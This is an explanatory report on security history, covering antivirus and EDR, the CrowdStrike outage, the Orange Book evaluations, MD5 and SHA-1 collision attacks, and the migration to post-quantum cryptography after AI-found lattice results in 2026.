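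Axelsson then compared the requirement with published test results. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high. The best signature-based detectors came close to what the imagined site needed, although their detection rates fell sharply against attacks they had not seen before. The evidence was thin, with only one usable study of detectors that looked for unusual behaviour. But it means that companies had a practical reason to stay with signatures in 2000. The critics were right that signatures were weak, but the alternative still raised too many false alarms for most companies to use.

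### The New York Times breach

In January 2013 The New York Times reported that intruders had been inside its network and had obtained passwords for reporters and other employees. The newspaper and its security consultants had secretly tracked them to build better defences (Perlroth, 2013, *Hackers in China Attacked The Times for Last 4 Months*). According to SecurityWeek's *New York Times Hacking Highlights Importance of New Security Defenses*, the attackers seemed to want the names of people who had talked to reporters about China's prime minister.

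The attackers who broke into the New York Times installed 45 pieces of custom malware over three months. The newspaper's antivirus software, made by Symantec, recognised one of them. *New York Times Hacked by China* (2013), on Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, quotes these figures along with Symantec's reply that "Anti-virus software alone is not enough."

The attackers used 45 custom malware samples, which was a lot for an intrusion involving 53 computers. In Threatpost's *Inside the Targeted Attack on The New York Times*, Richard Bejtlich of Mandiant, the firm that investigated the breach, says that attackers usually need only one or two for an intrusion of that size. The attack was close to the worst case for signatures, because a program written for one target is unlikely to have had an earlier victim.

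Symantec's reply was self-interested but reasonable. The company already sold behaviour-based blocking as part of its security suite, and as SecurityWeek noted, no outsider had established which product the Times used or whether those features were switched on. The breach is therefore good evidence against relying on signatures to stop a capable attacker who has chosen a specific target, but it doesn't show whether behavioural detection would have done better.

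### Symantec calls antivirus "dead"

In May 2014 Brian Dye, Symantec's senior vice president for information security, told The Wall Street Journal that antivirus was "dead". He estimated that it stopped about 45% of attacks. The Register's *Symantec* (2014) reported that antivirus software still brought in around 40% of the company's revenue.

Dye's remark was partly about business. He said Symantec no longer thought of antivirus as "a moneymaker in any way". Free scanners had turned signature matching into a commodity, and on the day the interview appeared Symantec announced two new services to help companies with advanced threats. The remark also came late. Hackett (2014), in *No, anti-virus software isn’t dead (yet)*, reports that most specialists thought antivirus had lost its leading place seven or eight years earlier. Dye told Hackett that his point was narrower than the headline: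 "The era of antivirus-only is over."

Krebs replied that antivirus was still a useful, if antiquated, layer because criminals do not always pay for a crypting service, and some of those services are bad. Schneier agreed in *Is Antivirus Dead?* (Schneier on Security, 2014). He wrote that antivirus would not stop malware designed to evade it, but would still stop the random, unsophisticated attacks that make up the internet's "background radiation".

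Lemos (2014), in *Symantec Adding Defenses, Not Ditching Endpoint Security*, supports them with Microsoft's finding that computers with missing or outdated antivirus were 5.5 times as likely to be infected as patched computers with up-to-date security software. This probably overstates what antivirus contributes, because the second group's other software was also patched, and its owners may have been more careful in general.

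The two detection figures differ because they count different attacks. The figure of one in 45, about 2%, is for custom malware aimed at one newspaper, while 45% is an executive's estimate for attacks in general, with no published method. A detection rate means little without a description of the attacker. Most of the danger to a home user in 2014 came from common, untargeted malware, and signatures were still a decent defence against it.

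Old rules helped keep up demand for antivirus. Lemos notes that some companies needed it to comply with regulations such as the payment card industry's security standard, and free products were enough for that. A company could therefore satisfy its auditors with a defence that the largest vendor no longer considered sufficient.

### Endpoint detection and response

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) took over as the default tool. An endpoint is any device on a network where people or programs do their work, such as a laptop or a server. EDR installs a small program, called a sensor, on each endpoint. The sensor records which programs start, what started them, which files they change and which addresses they contact. It usually sends these records to a central system that searches them for suspicious combinations. If the system finds one, it can stop the program or disconnect the machine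 from the network, and an analyst can use the records to see how the intruder got in.

Suppose an employee opens a document, and the word processor starts a command-line tool, which downloads a file and then reads saved passwords. Administrators use command-line tools every day, and many programs download files. But word processors rarely set off this whole chain, so EDR can flag it even if nobody has seen the document or the downloaded file before.

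Looking at combinations also partly solves the base-rate problem. In the example of 1,000,000 records, suppose the system raises an alert only when two independent signs appear together, each with the same 99% detection rate and 0.1% false alarm rate. The expected number of false alerts drops from about 1,000 a day to one, and about 95% of alerts are real. The improvement is smaller in practice because real signs are never fully independent, and an administrator doing something unusual tends to set off several at once.

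EDR has a more modest goal than antivirus signature scanning, which is meant to keep malware from running. It is designed on the assumption that some attacks will get in and must be found before they do much harm. Hackett cites a 2013 forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending would shift towards this approach, with rapid detection and response taking 60% of corporate security budgets by 2020, up from less than 10%.

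In May 2021, Executive Order 14028, which also called for zero trust plans, required civilian federal agencies to deploy EDR. The White House budget office issued detailed instructions that October. The institutional lag is 34 years counting from Denning's journal article, or 37 from Cohen's paper, but both figures overstate how long the change took. If the specialists Hackett spoke to were right, antivirus had lost its leading place by about 2007, so the government's rule mostly confirmed a change the industry had already made. That also makes the forcing event hard to name. The Times breach exposed the weakness of antivirus in public, and the SolarWinds attack explains the timing of the order, but the pressure had built up over thousands of smaller failures.

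### The CrowdStrike outage

EDR needs deep access to the computers it watches, and one vendor's mistake on 19 July 2024 showed the risk of that access. CrowdStrike, one of the largest sellers of EDR, sent its customers a routine update that described new suspicious behaviour for its sensor to look for. One rule in the update examined a 21st piece of data, but the sensor supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the missing item, it accessed memory it should not have.

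CrowdStrike's sensor ran partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, so that malware could not easily hide from it or switch it off. When the sensor crashed, Windows crashed too, whereas an ordinary program would have crashed alone. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but machines that could not start could not reliably download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

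Signature updates could cause the same kind of damage. In 2010 McAfee released a signature that wrongly identified a vital Windows file as a virus, disabling computers around the world. EDR vendors still had to write descriptions of suspicious behaviour and rush them to every customer, even though EDR was meant to free defenders from stored patterns. They kept the old distribution system and its pressure to skip slow testing. CrowdStrike sent this update to everyone at once rather than to a small group first.

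Cohen warned in 1984 that identical defences everywhere would leave room for an "ultimate virus" that beat them all, and he recommended variety. The same argument applies to accidents, since millions of computers failed within hours because they ran the same sensor and received the same file. Any comparison between a new defence and the one it replaced should therefore include the damage the new one can do when it fails, though the affected companies might not have been safer with antivirus alone.

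### Intrusions without malware

Many intruders now bring no malware for a scanner to find. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) reports that 51% of the company's detections involved no malware in 2020, 71% in 2022 and 82% in 2025. These intruders log in with a stolen password or persuade someone to let them in, then work with tools that are already on the machine or that administrators commonly use.

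In 2025, a criminal group used only legitimate programs to try to steal files from an American law firm. The group persuaded an employee to grant access to a workstation through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help program. Less than three minutes later, it tried to copy files out with WinSCP, a common file-transfer tool. The firewall, a defence from the older paradigm, blocked the connection, which gave the defenders some time. The group then switched to Google Drive, but CrowdStrike's analysts noticed the activity before the copying was finished.

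CrowdStrike sells EDR, so these figures also serve as marketing. They cover only what its sensors and analysts detected among its own customers, not all attacks, and may omit ordinary malware that another layer stopped earlier. Still, a steady rise over six years is hard to explain by marketing alone, and Microsoft (2026), a competitor, also reports that threats increasingly move through trusted identities, software and suppliers.

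Intruders have also become faster. According to CrowdStrike, the average time between a criminal's first access and their move to a second machine fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 minutes in 2025. Even if these intrusions did involve malware, a signature that arrived within a day would be too late for most of them. Half an hour also leaves little time for an analyst with a queue of alerts to respond.

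AI is now making the queue of alerts longer. Behavioural detection relies on an attacker's actions standing out from normal ones, but AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, do many things that used to be unusual, such as running long series of commands at high speed. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) found that agents set off 2.5 times as many leads for the company's analysts as manual activity did, which made malicious behaviour harder to pick out. As with Cohen's compiler, the same action may be an attack or legitimate work. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts in security teams rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that only 5.8% of them were genuine risks.

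## The Orange Book: government security tests that products outran

In the 1980s the US government tested the security of commercial computer systems and published grades that agencies could consult before buying. It based the grades on the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, which the Defense Department published in August 1983 and reissued with a few changes in December 1985. Most people called it the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover. According to FAS's *The Rainbow Books*, a directive required its use throughout the department.

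The programme began with a need at the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, whose flights were mostly unclassified. By 1970 the Command wanted to handle its occasional secret missions on the same mainframe, a large central computer that many people used through terminals, including some without security clearance. As Lipner recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), an expert task force had just advised that no existing technology could protect classified data on such an open machine. The government paid for research and prototypes through most of the 1970s, then decided that companies should build security into their ordinary products. A new National Computer Security Center, founded in 1981 inside the National Security Agency (NSA), would evaluate those products.

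### The seven classes

Each class added to the requirements of the one below. A higher class meant more security features and more assurance, which is the evidence that those features work. The last column shows how many evaluations ended at each class, from figures Lipner compiled.

| Class | Main additions | Evaluations, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None (minimal protection) | – |
| C1 | Users log in and decide who may use their files | 1 |
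| C2 | The system logs users' actions and clears old data from storage before reusing it | 32 |
| B1 | Data carries secrecy labels, with access rules that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | The vendor documents a formal security policy, analyses hidden channels and strictly controls changes | 6 |
| B3 | The security core is simpler, and the system detects and responds to intrusions | 5 |
| A1 | The vendor specifies the design mathematically and verifies it | 4 |

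The total is 76, but the number of different products is smaller, because some vendors put several versions through.

The biggest step was from C2 to B1. In the C classes, the owner of a file could share it with anyone. From B1 upwards the system enforced two rules, whatever the owner wanted. If L(s) is the clearance of a user or program and L(o) is the secrecy level of a file, then:

- reading requires L(s) ≥ L(o)
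- writing requires L(o) ≥ L(s)

The first rule stops someone with Secret clearance from reading a Top Secret file. For the second, suppose an officer runs a useful program without knowing that an enemy has hidden code in it, and the code tries to copy a Top Secret file into an unclassified one. The second rule blocks the copy even though the officer is allowed to read the file.

The Center's staff called B1 "training wheels". They expected vendors to get their existing products through C2, add the labels for B1, and then move on to the higher classes, where the serious protection was.

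### From application to certificate

The National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Product Evaluation Program Procedures*, in a version from the late 1990s, sets out the route to a grade:

1. The vendor, which had to be an American company, sent NSA a proposal. NSA checked the likely demand, the company's finances and whether the design could plausibly meet the criteria.
2. A small team made a quick technical assessment and reported within three weeks. It could recommend rejection, or a period of advice from NSA or from commercial consultants.
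3. About five evaluators spent seven to ten days checking that the product and its paperwork were ready.
4. In the evaluation itself, the vendor trained the evaluators, who then studied the design and presented their analysis to a review board. They tested the product at a site the vendor provided and took the results back to the board.
5. NSA's management made the final decision and added the product to the Evaluated Products List.
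6. To keep the grade for later versions, the vendor had to analyse each change for its effect on security. For C2 and B1 products, it also had to present the relevant changes to the board.

The evaluation was supposed to start about eight months before the product's release, if a team was free. The grade covered only the product, and other officials had to judge whether it suited a particular site.

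The criteria were hard to apply. A draft of the Orange Book had listed IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to mainframe files, as an example of C2. In 1984 RACF received only C1, apparently because it did not clear old data from reused storage. IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the system too much. Vendors and evaluators argued about wording in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. By the mid-1980s evaluators also wanted detailed design documents for C2 and B1 products, although the Orange Book required very little at those levels. According to Lipner, vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the developers.

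### The Multics evaluation

Multics, a time-sharing system sold by Honeywell, should have been easy to evaluate, since the Orange Book's class B2 was written with it in mind. The evaluation still took two years and nine months, from December 1982 to September 1985. Van Vleck tells the story in *B2 Security Evaluation*, with help from people who took part.

The evaluators drew up 106 hypotheses about possible flaws, explored 84 and confirmed 70. About three-quarters of the flaws were not exploitable, but five were critical and let a logged-in user take over the whole system. Olin Sibert, a Multics expert who worked with the evaluators, had been confident they would find nothing serious. He wrote a successful attack the evening after their first day of brainstorming. All five critical flaws were programming mistakes that Honeywell could easily fix, and the company tightened its code reviews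 afterwards.

Engineers also looked for covert channels, ways of passing information that the access rules do not cover. For example, a Top Secret program might send data one bit at a time by locking and unlocking a shared file while an unclassified program checks whether the file is locked. One engineer's tool leaked data from Top Secret to Unclassified at up to 110 baud, or about ten characters a second.

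The evaluation therefore made Multics safer, but few customers benefited for long. Sibert recalls that the evaluators made many compromises to finish, and accepted promises of further testing and documentation. The manufacturer cancelled Multics in June 1986, the month the final report came out, and the promised work was never done.

### Mainframes, secrets and stable products

The Orange Book rested on three threat assumptions. The first was that the danger lay in a central computer shared by people with different clearances. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a retrospective by Schaefer, one of the Orange Book's architects, confirms that the book's classes were explicitly meant for standalone systems. Personal computers removed much of the need to keep users of one machine apart, and networks moved the danger to the connections between machines. The Multics evaluation had left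 out the software that linked the system to the internet. As late as 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to machines with no network connection and with floppy drives disabled.

Some evaluators still judged systems as if they were mainframes, even when that model no longer fitted. One vendor's system included a computer that did only administrative work and ran no untrusted software. The evaluators still insisted that it have an isolated security core, as if hostile users shared the machine.

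The second assumption was that security mainly meant keeping classified data secret. Banks cared more about preventing unauthorised changes to their records, and Lipner found that by 1990 it was clear commercial customers would not use the mandatory rules. The rules were awkward even for the armed forces. Under a strict reading, a program that has opened a Top Secret message cannot write an unclassified reply, even if the reply contains nothing secret. In 1984, the Naval Research Laboratory published work showing that a military message system built on these rules was almost unusable. Designers could exempt certain trusted programs, but each exemption weakened the guarantee.

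The third assumption was that a product would stay the same long enough to be worth examining. Vendors often released several new versions before evaluators had finished with one, much as new AI models are now released before studies of older ones are finished. Evaluators also interpreted the same criteria more strictly as threats grew, so a company that applied in 1983 had to spend more than one that had applied in 1981. Earl Boebert, who managed Honeywell's Multics work for the government, calls this "criteria creep". The NSA could either freeze the interpretation and approve outdated products, or make the first company pay for another evaluation. Boebert thinks this problem is why the whole idea failed.

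### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation's attempt at class A1 ran into most of these difficulties. In 1981 it conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers. A security kernel is a small core program that checks every request for data and is meant to be simple enough to analyse completely. Digital had a prototype running by 1984 but did not start full testing with outside users until late 1989.

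By then the hardware it ran on was slow compared with newer VAX machines, and much of the market had moved from shared computers to workstations. To save time, Digital had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting office machines, and potential customers complained. The developers were confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled it in 1990 without selling it.

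Lipner, the manager responsible for the decision, attributes it to too small a market. Van Vleck adds that networking and a graphical interface would have cost too much to develop and evaluate. US export controls would probably have prevented many foreign sales, including some to allies. Some of Lipner's colleagues thought there were enough customers, but other companies' experience supports the decision. IBM built a B2 operating system for personal computers, then stopped marketing it and gave it to a security firm. The original version of Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, sold fewer than 30 copies.

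The government wanted secure products without having to be their only customer, but it bought too little to change what vendors made. Long evaluations made the problem worse by delaying products and making them more expensive than their rivals. They sold badly, which left fewer buyers to share the cost of the next product. Agencies would also ask for strong security in a tender and then waive the requirement.

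In 1987 the government settled for a lower standard. Under a new policy with the slogan "C2 by '92", it told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The number of evaluations rose, but late. Only 30 of the 76 were complete by the end of 1992, and the busiest year was 1994, with 17. No vendor began a new system aimed at B2 or above.

### The Common Criteria

Other countries had set up their own schemes, partly because the American one was closed to foreign vendors, so companies selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. The Common Criteria, an international standard signed in 1999, replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. It also separated features from assurance. According to *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a 2013 retrospective, the Orange Book's fixed packages were well thought out but did not suit other kinds of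 product.

Under the Common Criteria, a group of experts can write a protection profile, which lists the security requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall. A vendor then has its product evaluated against that list. In the early years, evaluators still asked for the same mass of design documents. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products did no better under attack than the rest. By 2005, some national schemes were questioning the process. The members eventually concluded that the detailed examinations brought no benefit, and moved to narrow profiles that state exactly which features a product needs and the tests for them.

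The bluntest official criticism came in March 2014, when the US scheme that succeeded the National Computer Security Center declared that broad evaluation of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify its cost. Insiders had complained about the delays much earlier. Van Vleck quotes Schaefer, a former senior member of the Center, as writing that the process "made slow look fast in comparison."

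The institutional lag is 15 years if measured from the Naval Research Laboratory's criticism in 1984 to the Common Criteria in 1999. But the new standard at first kept the old style of examination, which the United States gave up only in 2014, 30 years after the criticism. No obvious event forced the change. The rules changed after vendors and customers had gradually lost interest.

The newer arrangements account for products that change. The expert group for network devices, ND iTC (2025), released version 4.0 of its evaluation guide in November 2025, the seventh revision since February 2015. FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, lets evaluators work alongside a product's developers and can extend a certificate to later versions without starting again. The Orange Book programme had tried both practices, but its examinations were much broader.

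### Whether faster testing lowered assurance

A test that checks whether a login screen locks after several wrong passwords is quick and easy to repeat, but it would not have found the worst flaws in Multics. People who understood the system found those by spending months reading its code and trying to break in. In that sense, the narrower tests give less assurance. ISO and IEC, which publish the Common Criteria as an international standard, warn in a draft that unsuitable methods or irrelevant security properties can produce "meaningless evaluation results".

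Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, argue that Multics was more secure than the systems on sale when they wrote. They knew Multics well, having broken into an early version in the 1970s, but Schell had also championed it and helped run the Center. If they are right, ordinary computing became less secure in at least one respect while the evaluation programme was running. According to *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on an NSA project, the agency turned to perimeter defence, monitoring and risk management in the late 1990s, and its advisory board warned about the commercial technology that dominated the most sensitive government systems.

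But few products had the deeper kind of assurance: only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, and hardly anyone bought the resulting products. At C2 and B1, where most of the effort went, much of the extra time was spent producing documents. *Vendor Security Assessment*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises telecoms operators not to rely solely on a vendor's paperwork, and to use spot checks and evidence taken from the product itself. For an ordinary product, a narrow test of the version on sale is probably more useful than a long report on a withdrawn one. So the change seems to have reduced assurance only a little for most buyers, but a good deal for the few who needed protection from a determined attacker.

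The programme's defenders can argue that vendors learned from it. Van Vleck thinks the B2 effort replaced "wishful thinking" about security with more rigorous analysis, and Honeywell's separate security reviews continued after the rating. Most major vendors had their operating systems evaluated at C2, and the features that class required are now common. Lipner accepts that the Orange Book made vendors more aware of security, but doubts that it was worth the effort, since they might have added the same features anyway. He also thinks that the research on mandatory rules and formal models was largely wasted, and that the programme did more harm than good.

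## Retiring broken hash functions and preparing for quantum computers

Cryptographers measure an algorithm's strength by the number of computing steps the best published attack needs, whereas there was no agreed measure of how far the Orange Book had fallen behind. The number of steps falls as researchers publish better attacks, so a standards body can set a retirement date while an attack would still take too much computing to carry out. NIST did this with a hash function called SHA-1 and is now doing it with the encryption that quantum computers threaten. Many users have switched years later than the standards specified.

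### What a collision lets an attacker do

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. MD5, which Ronald Rivest of MIT designed in 1991, produces a 128-bit hash. SHA-1, which the NSA designed and NIST adopted in 1995, produces a 160-bit hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter of the file gives an entirely different hash. Nobody should be able to work out the file from its hash.

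These properties let people prove later that they knew a secret. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on a recent case. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, knew the title of an unpublished Anthropic paper and posted its hash. Michael DeBono then recovered the title by using two AI models to guess until one guess gave the same hash. This did not break the hash function, because no hash function can hide a text that someone can guess.

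A collision is a pair of different files with the same hash. Collisions must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but a good function makes them too hard to find. For a hash of *n* bits, trying files at random produces a collision after about 2^(n/2) attempts, for the same reason that a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. That is 2^64 attempts for MD5 and 2^80 for SHA-1.

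Collisions are dangerous because a digital signature covers a file's hash, not the file itself. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a small file stating that a certain cryptographic key belongs to the bank's web address. A certificate authority, a company that browsers trust to check such claims, has signed it. An attacker who can make collisions can forge a certificate like this:

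1. The attacker prepares two certificates with the same hash. One is an honest certificate for the attacker's own website, and the other makes a claim that no authority would approve.
2. The attacker asks the authority to sign the honest one.
3. The authority checks it, computes the hash and signs that.
4. The attacker copies the signature onto the other certificate. It is valid there too, because the hashes match.

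The attacker never needs to steal the authority's secret key.

### MD5 and the forged certificate authority

Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found a first weakness in MD5 in 1993. In 1996 the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin produced a collision in its central component, though with starting values that MD5 itself does not use. He advised designers to stop using MD5 in signature schemes. Since nobody had yet found a collision in the full MD5 function, companies could keep using it and truthfully call it unbroken.

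That lasted until August 2004, when Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues presented collisions for the full MD5 function. Finding one took about an hour on a large IBM computer, and within two years other researchers could do it on a laptop in about a minute. Defenders of MD5 could still reasonably argue that the colliding files were meaningless strings, while a certificate has to contain particular names and dates. Researchers refuted this argument in stages, and by 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger could start with two different texts of their choice and add blocks of data to each until the hashes matched, a method called a chosen-prefix collision.

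In December 2008, Stevens and six others used it to forge a certificate authority. They targeted RapidSSL, which still signed with MD5 and gave its certificates consecutive serial numbers. The team had to predict the serial number and the exact second of issue, because RapidSSL would add them to the legitimate certificate before signing. They computed the collision on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles and succeeded on the fourth attempt, having spent less than $700 on certificates. The forged certificate gave them the powers of an authority, so they could have impersonated any secure website to any common browser. To make it harmless, they gave it an expiry date in 2004.

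RapidSSL stopped using MD5 within hours of the announcement, so the technical work cannot have caused its four-year delay. In March 2011 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, declared MD5 unacceptable for digital signatures. The institutional lag was about 15 years from Dobbertin's advice in 1996, and only the last two and a quarter years came after the forged certificate.

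### Flame

The rule came too late to stop Flame, a spying program that researchers discovered in May 2012 on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. An infected machine could pose as Microsoft's update service on a local network and offer other machines a copy of Flame as a Windows update. Windows accepted the copy because it carried a signature that appeared to come from Microsoft.

The attackers had got it through an obscure Microsoft service that issued certificates to companies licensing remote-desktop software and still signed them with MD5. On newer versions of Windows, a restriction in these certificates stopped them from being used to sign programs, so the attackers used a collision to make one without the restriction. Microsoft had banned MD5 from its new code in 2005 but had not removed it from this older service.

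Stevens examined the forged certificate and found that its makers had used an unpublished chosen-prefix method, evidently the result of their own research. The resources needed for the best published attack are therefore only an upper limit on what the best-equipped attacker needs, since that attacker may have found a more efficient method.

MD5 was still in use long after Flame. In 2024, a team that included Stevens showed how to forge login approvals in RADIUS, a protocol that many companies and internet providers use to control access to their networks. RADIUS had relied on MD5 since the 1990s, and the forgery took a few minutes of computing. MD5 is still safe for some uses, such as detecting accidental damage to a file. Finding a file to match a given hash is far harder than finding two files with the same hash, and is still impractical for MD5.

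### SHA-1's falling number

In February 2005, Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced that they could find a SHA-1 collision in 2^69 operations, which is 2,048 times cheaper than the designed 2^80. It was still too expensive for them to try. The later history of the attack looks like this:

| Date | Result | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Intended strength | 2^80 |
| February 2005 | Theoretical attack | 2^69 |
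| August 2005 | Improved theoretical attack | 2^63 |
| February 2017 | First actual collision | 2^63.1 |
| January 2020 | First chosen-prefix collision | 2^63.4 |

The 2005 paper describing the first attack served as both the warning and the forcing event, and NIST responded within 13 months. In March 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and in any case after 2010. This was easier because NIST had already been planning to phase out SHA-1 by 2010, as computers were getting faster, and had published a stronger family of functions, SHA-2, in 2002.

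Agencies were not ready, and NIST later let them keep signing with SHA-1 until the end of 2013. The number of operations needed to find a collision barely changed, but the price of each operation kept falling. In 2012 Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, estimated that a collision would cost $2.8 million that year, $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. By October 2015, Stevens and two colleagues had lowered the estimate for that autumn to between $75,000 and $120,000. Certificate authorities were then considering a proposal to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for another year, and they withdrew it.

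In February 2017, Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published the first SHA-1 collision, two PDF files with different contents but the same hash. Finding it took the equivalent of 6,500 years on a single processor and 110 years on a single graphics chip. Google's Chrome browser had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates from public authorities the month before. But the collision broke the system where the WebKit browser engine's developers stored their code, after one of them added the two PDFs as a test.

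On the web, the schedule worked, but only just. Elsewhere SHA-1 stayed in use, often because old equipment could not check anything newer. The payment company Worldpay had to ask for an exception in 2016 because thousands of card terminals would otherwise have stopped working. In December 2022, NIST announced that it would withdraw SHA-1 from all remaining uses by 31 December 2030, after which the federal government may not buy products that contain it. The deadline falls almost 26 years after the first attack. A standards body can evidently act early, but its deadlines slip or do not cover the uses that are hardest to change.

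### Encryption that quantum computers threaten

A larger replacement is under way in public-key encryption, which lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key. The most common systems are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different problem and needs much shorter keys. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems quickly, though none that large exists yet.

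The official advice has already changed direction once. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), Steven Bellovin of Columbia University recalls that the NSA urged people in 2005 to move from RSA to elliptic curves, then in 2015 told those who hadn't moved to save their money for quantum-resistant systems. No standards for such systems existed yet. NIST ran an open competition and published the first ones in August 2024, 30 years after Shor's proof. The two main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions where certain distances are hard to compute.

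An adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer arrives, so waiting for the machine before switching would be too late. Michele Mosca of the University of Waterloo put this as an inequality. Let X be the number of years for which data must stay secret, Y the number of years the migration will take, and Z the number of years until someone can break the current cipher. Action is already late if

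X + Y > Z

The last message sent under the old cipher leaves in year Y and has to stay secret until year X + Y. If the cipher breaks before then, that message is exposed while it still matters. Suppose that a migration takes six years and the cipher will last 12:

| Data | X | X + Y | Result with Z = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping history | 1 | 7 | Five years to spare |
| Long-term business plans | 10 | 16 | Four years late |
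| State secrets | 75 | 81 | 69 years late |

To protect the business plans, the company would have to finish switching in two years (12 − 10) instead of six. Everything it sends from year two to year six will become readable too soon. For the state secrets, even an instant switch cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. The 75 years is Bellovin's figure for how long the NSA wants to keep some secrets.

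The weak point of the inequality is Z. Predictions of when a big enough quantum computer will exist vary widely, and some people doubt that one ever will. But an organisation doesn't need a precise date. With business plans like those above, it only has to decide whether it can accept the chance of a break within 16 years. If a sudden improvement in attacks cuts Z from 12 years to five, even the migration for the shopping history finishes two years too late. The same arithmetic can be adapted to AI safety frameworks by replacing the migration time with the time needed to build safeguards.

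Governments have now set dates for moving to post-quantum cryptography. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, requires federal agencies to move their most valuable and highest-impact systems to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. It excludes national security systems, which follow the NSA's rules, and calls for a regulation to hold many contractors to the 2030 date. Key agreement comes first because, as Mosca's inequality implies, an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a quantum computer is available, whereas a forger needs a working attack while the signature is still trusted.

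### Anthropic's lattice results

In 2026, AI models began finding attacks of their own. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two, neither of which affected any system in use. One was on a version of the common cipher AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. The other was on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic estimated that about 60 hours of work by the model reduced the effort needed to recover a key from HAWK's smallest version by a factor of 67 million, from 2^64 to 2^38. The larger versions are still impractical to attack.

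On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on results from an internal version of Claude. The papers followed two weeks of rumours, including false claims that RSA had been broken. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes an attack and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

The attack is a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, which repeat an algebraic pattern to save space and time. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use such lattices. The attack's running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows much more slowly than an exponential as the size *n* of the repeated pattern increases. For example, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512 for an attack that takes 2^n steps, but only from 2^64 to 2^81 for one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps.

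Those figures only illustrate the growth, and the real attack would take vastly more computation. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers whose members received the results two weeks early, estimated how much with help from AI models. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Older attacks would need far fewer, and even those are out of reach. The growth rate also matters less than it might seem, because the standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components. The computation the attack needs rises steeply with the number of components.

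The 2005 attack on SHA-1 was a more serious warning than the lattice attack, because it beat every known method against the function people were using, whereas the lattice attack does so only for sizes that nobody uses. CIRG still expects the lattice attack to improve soon, and cannot tell whether the improved versions will work against the real standards. The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and designing software so that a broken algorithm is easy to replace. It also urged NIST to standardise systems built on other kinds of mathematics, even if they are less efficient. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and the panel counted this as meaningful evidence in their favour.

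NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It also told organisations to speed up their migration aggressively. Soghoian (2026) adds in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST will soon publish an earlier timetable for retiring the old algorithms. In a 2024 draft, NIST had proposed discouraging the common key sizes for RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and forbidding both algorithms altogether after 2035.

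### The undisclosed weaknesses

A separate set of discoveries caused much of the hurry. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of national security systems to accelerate their migration at once. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

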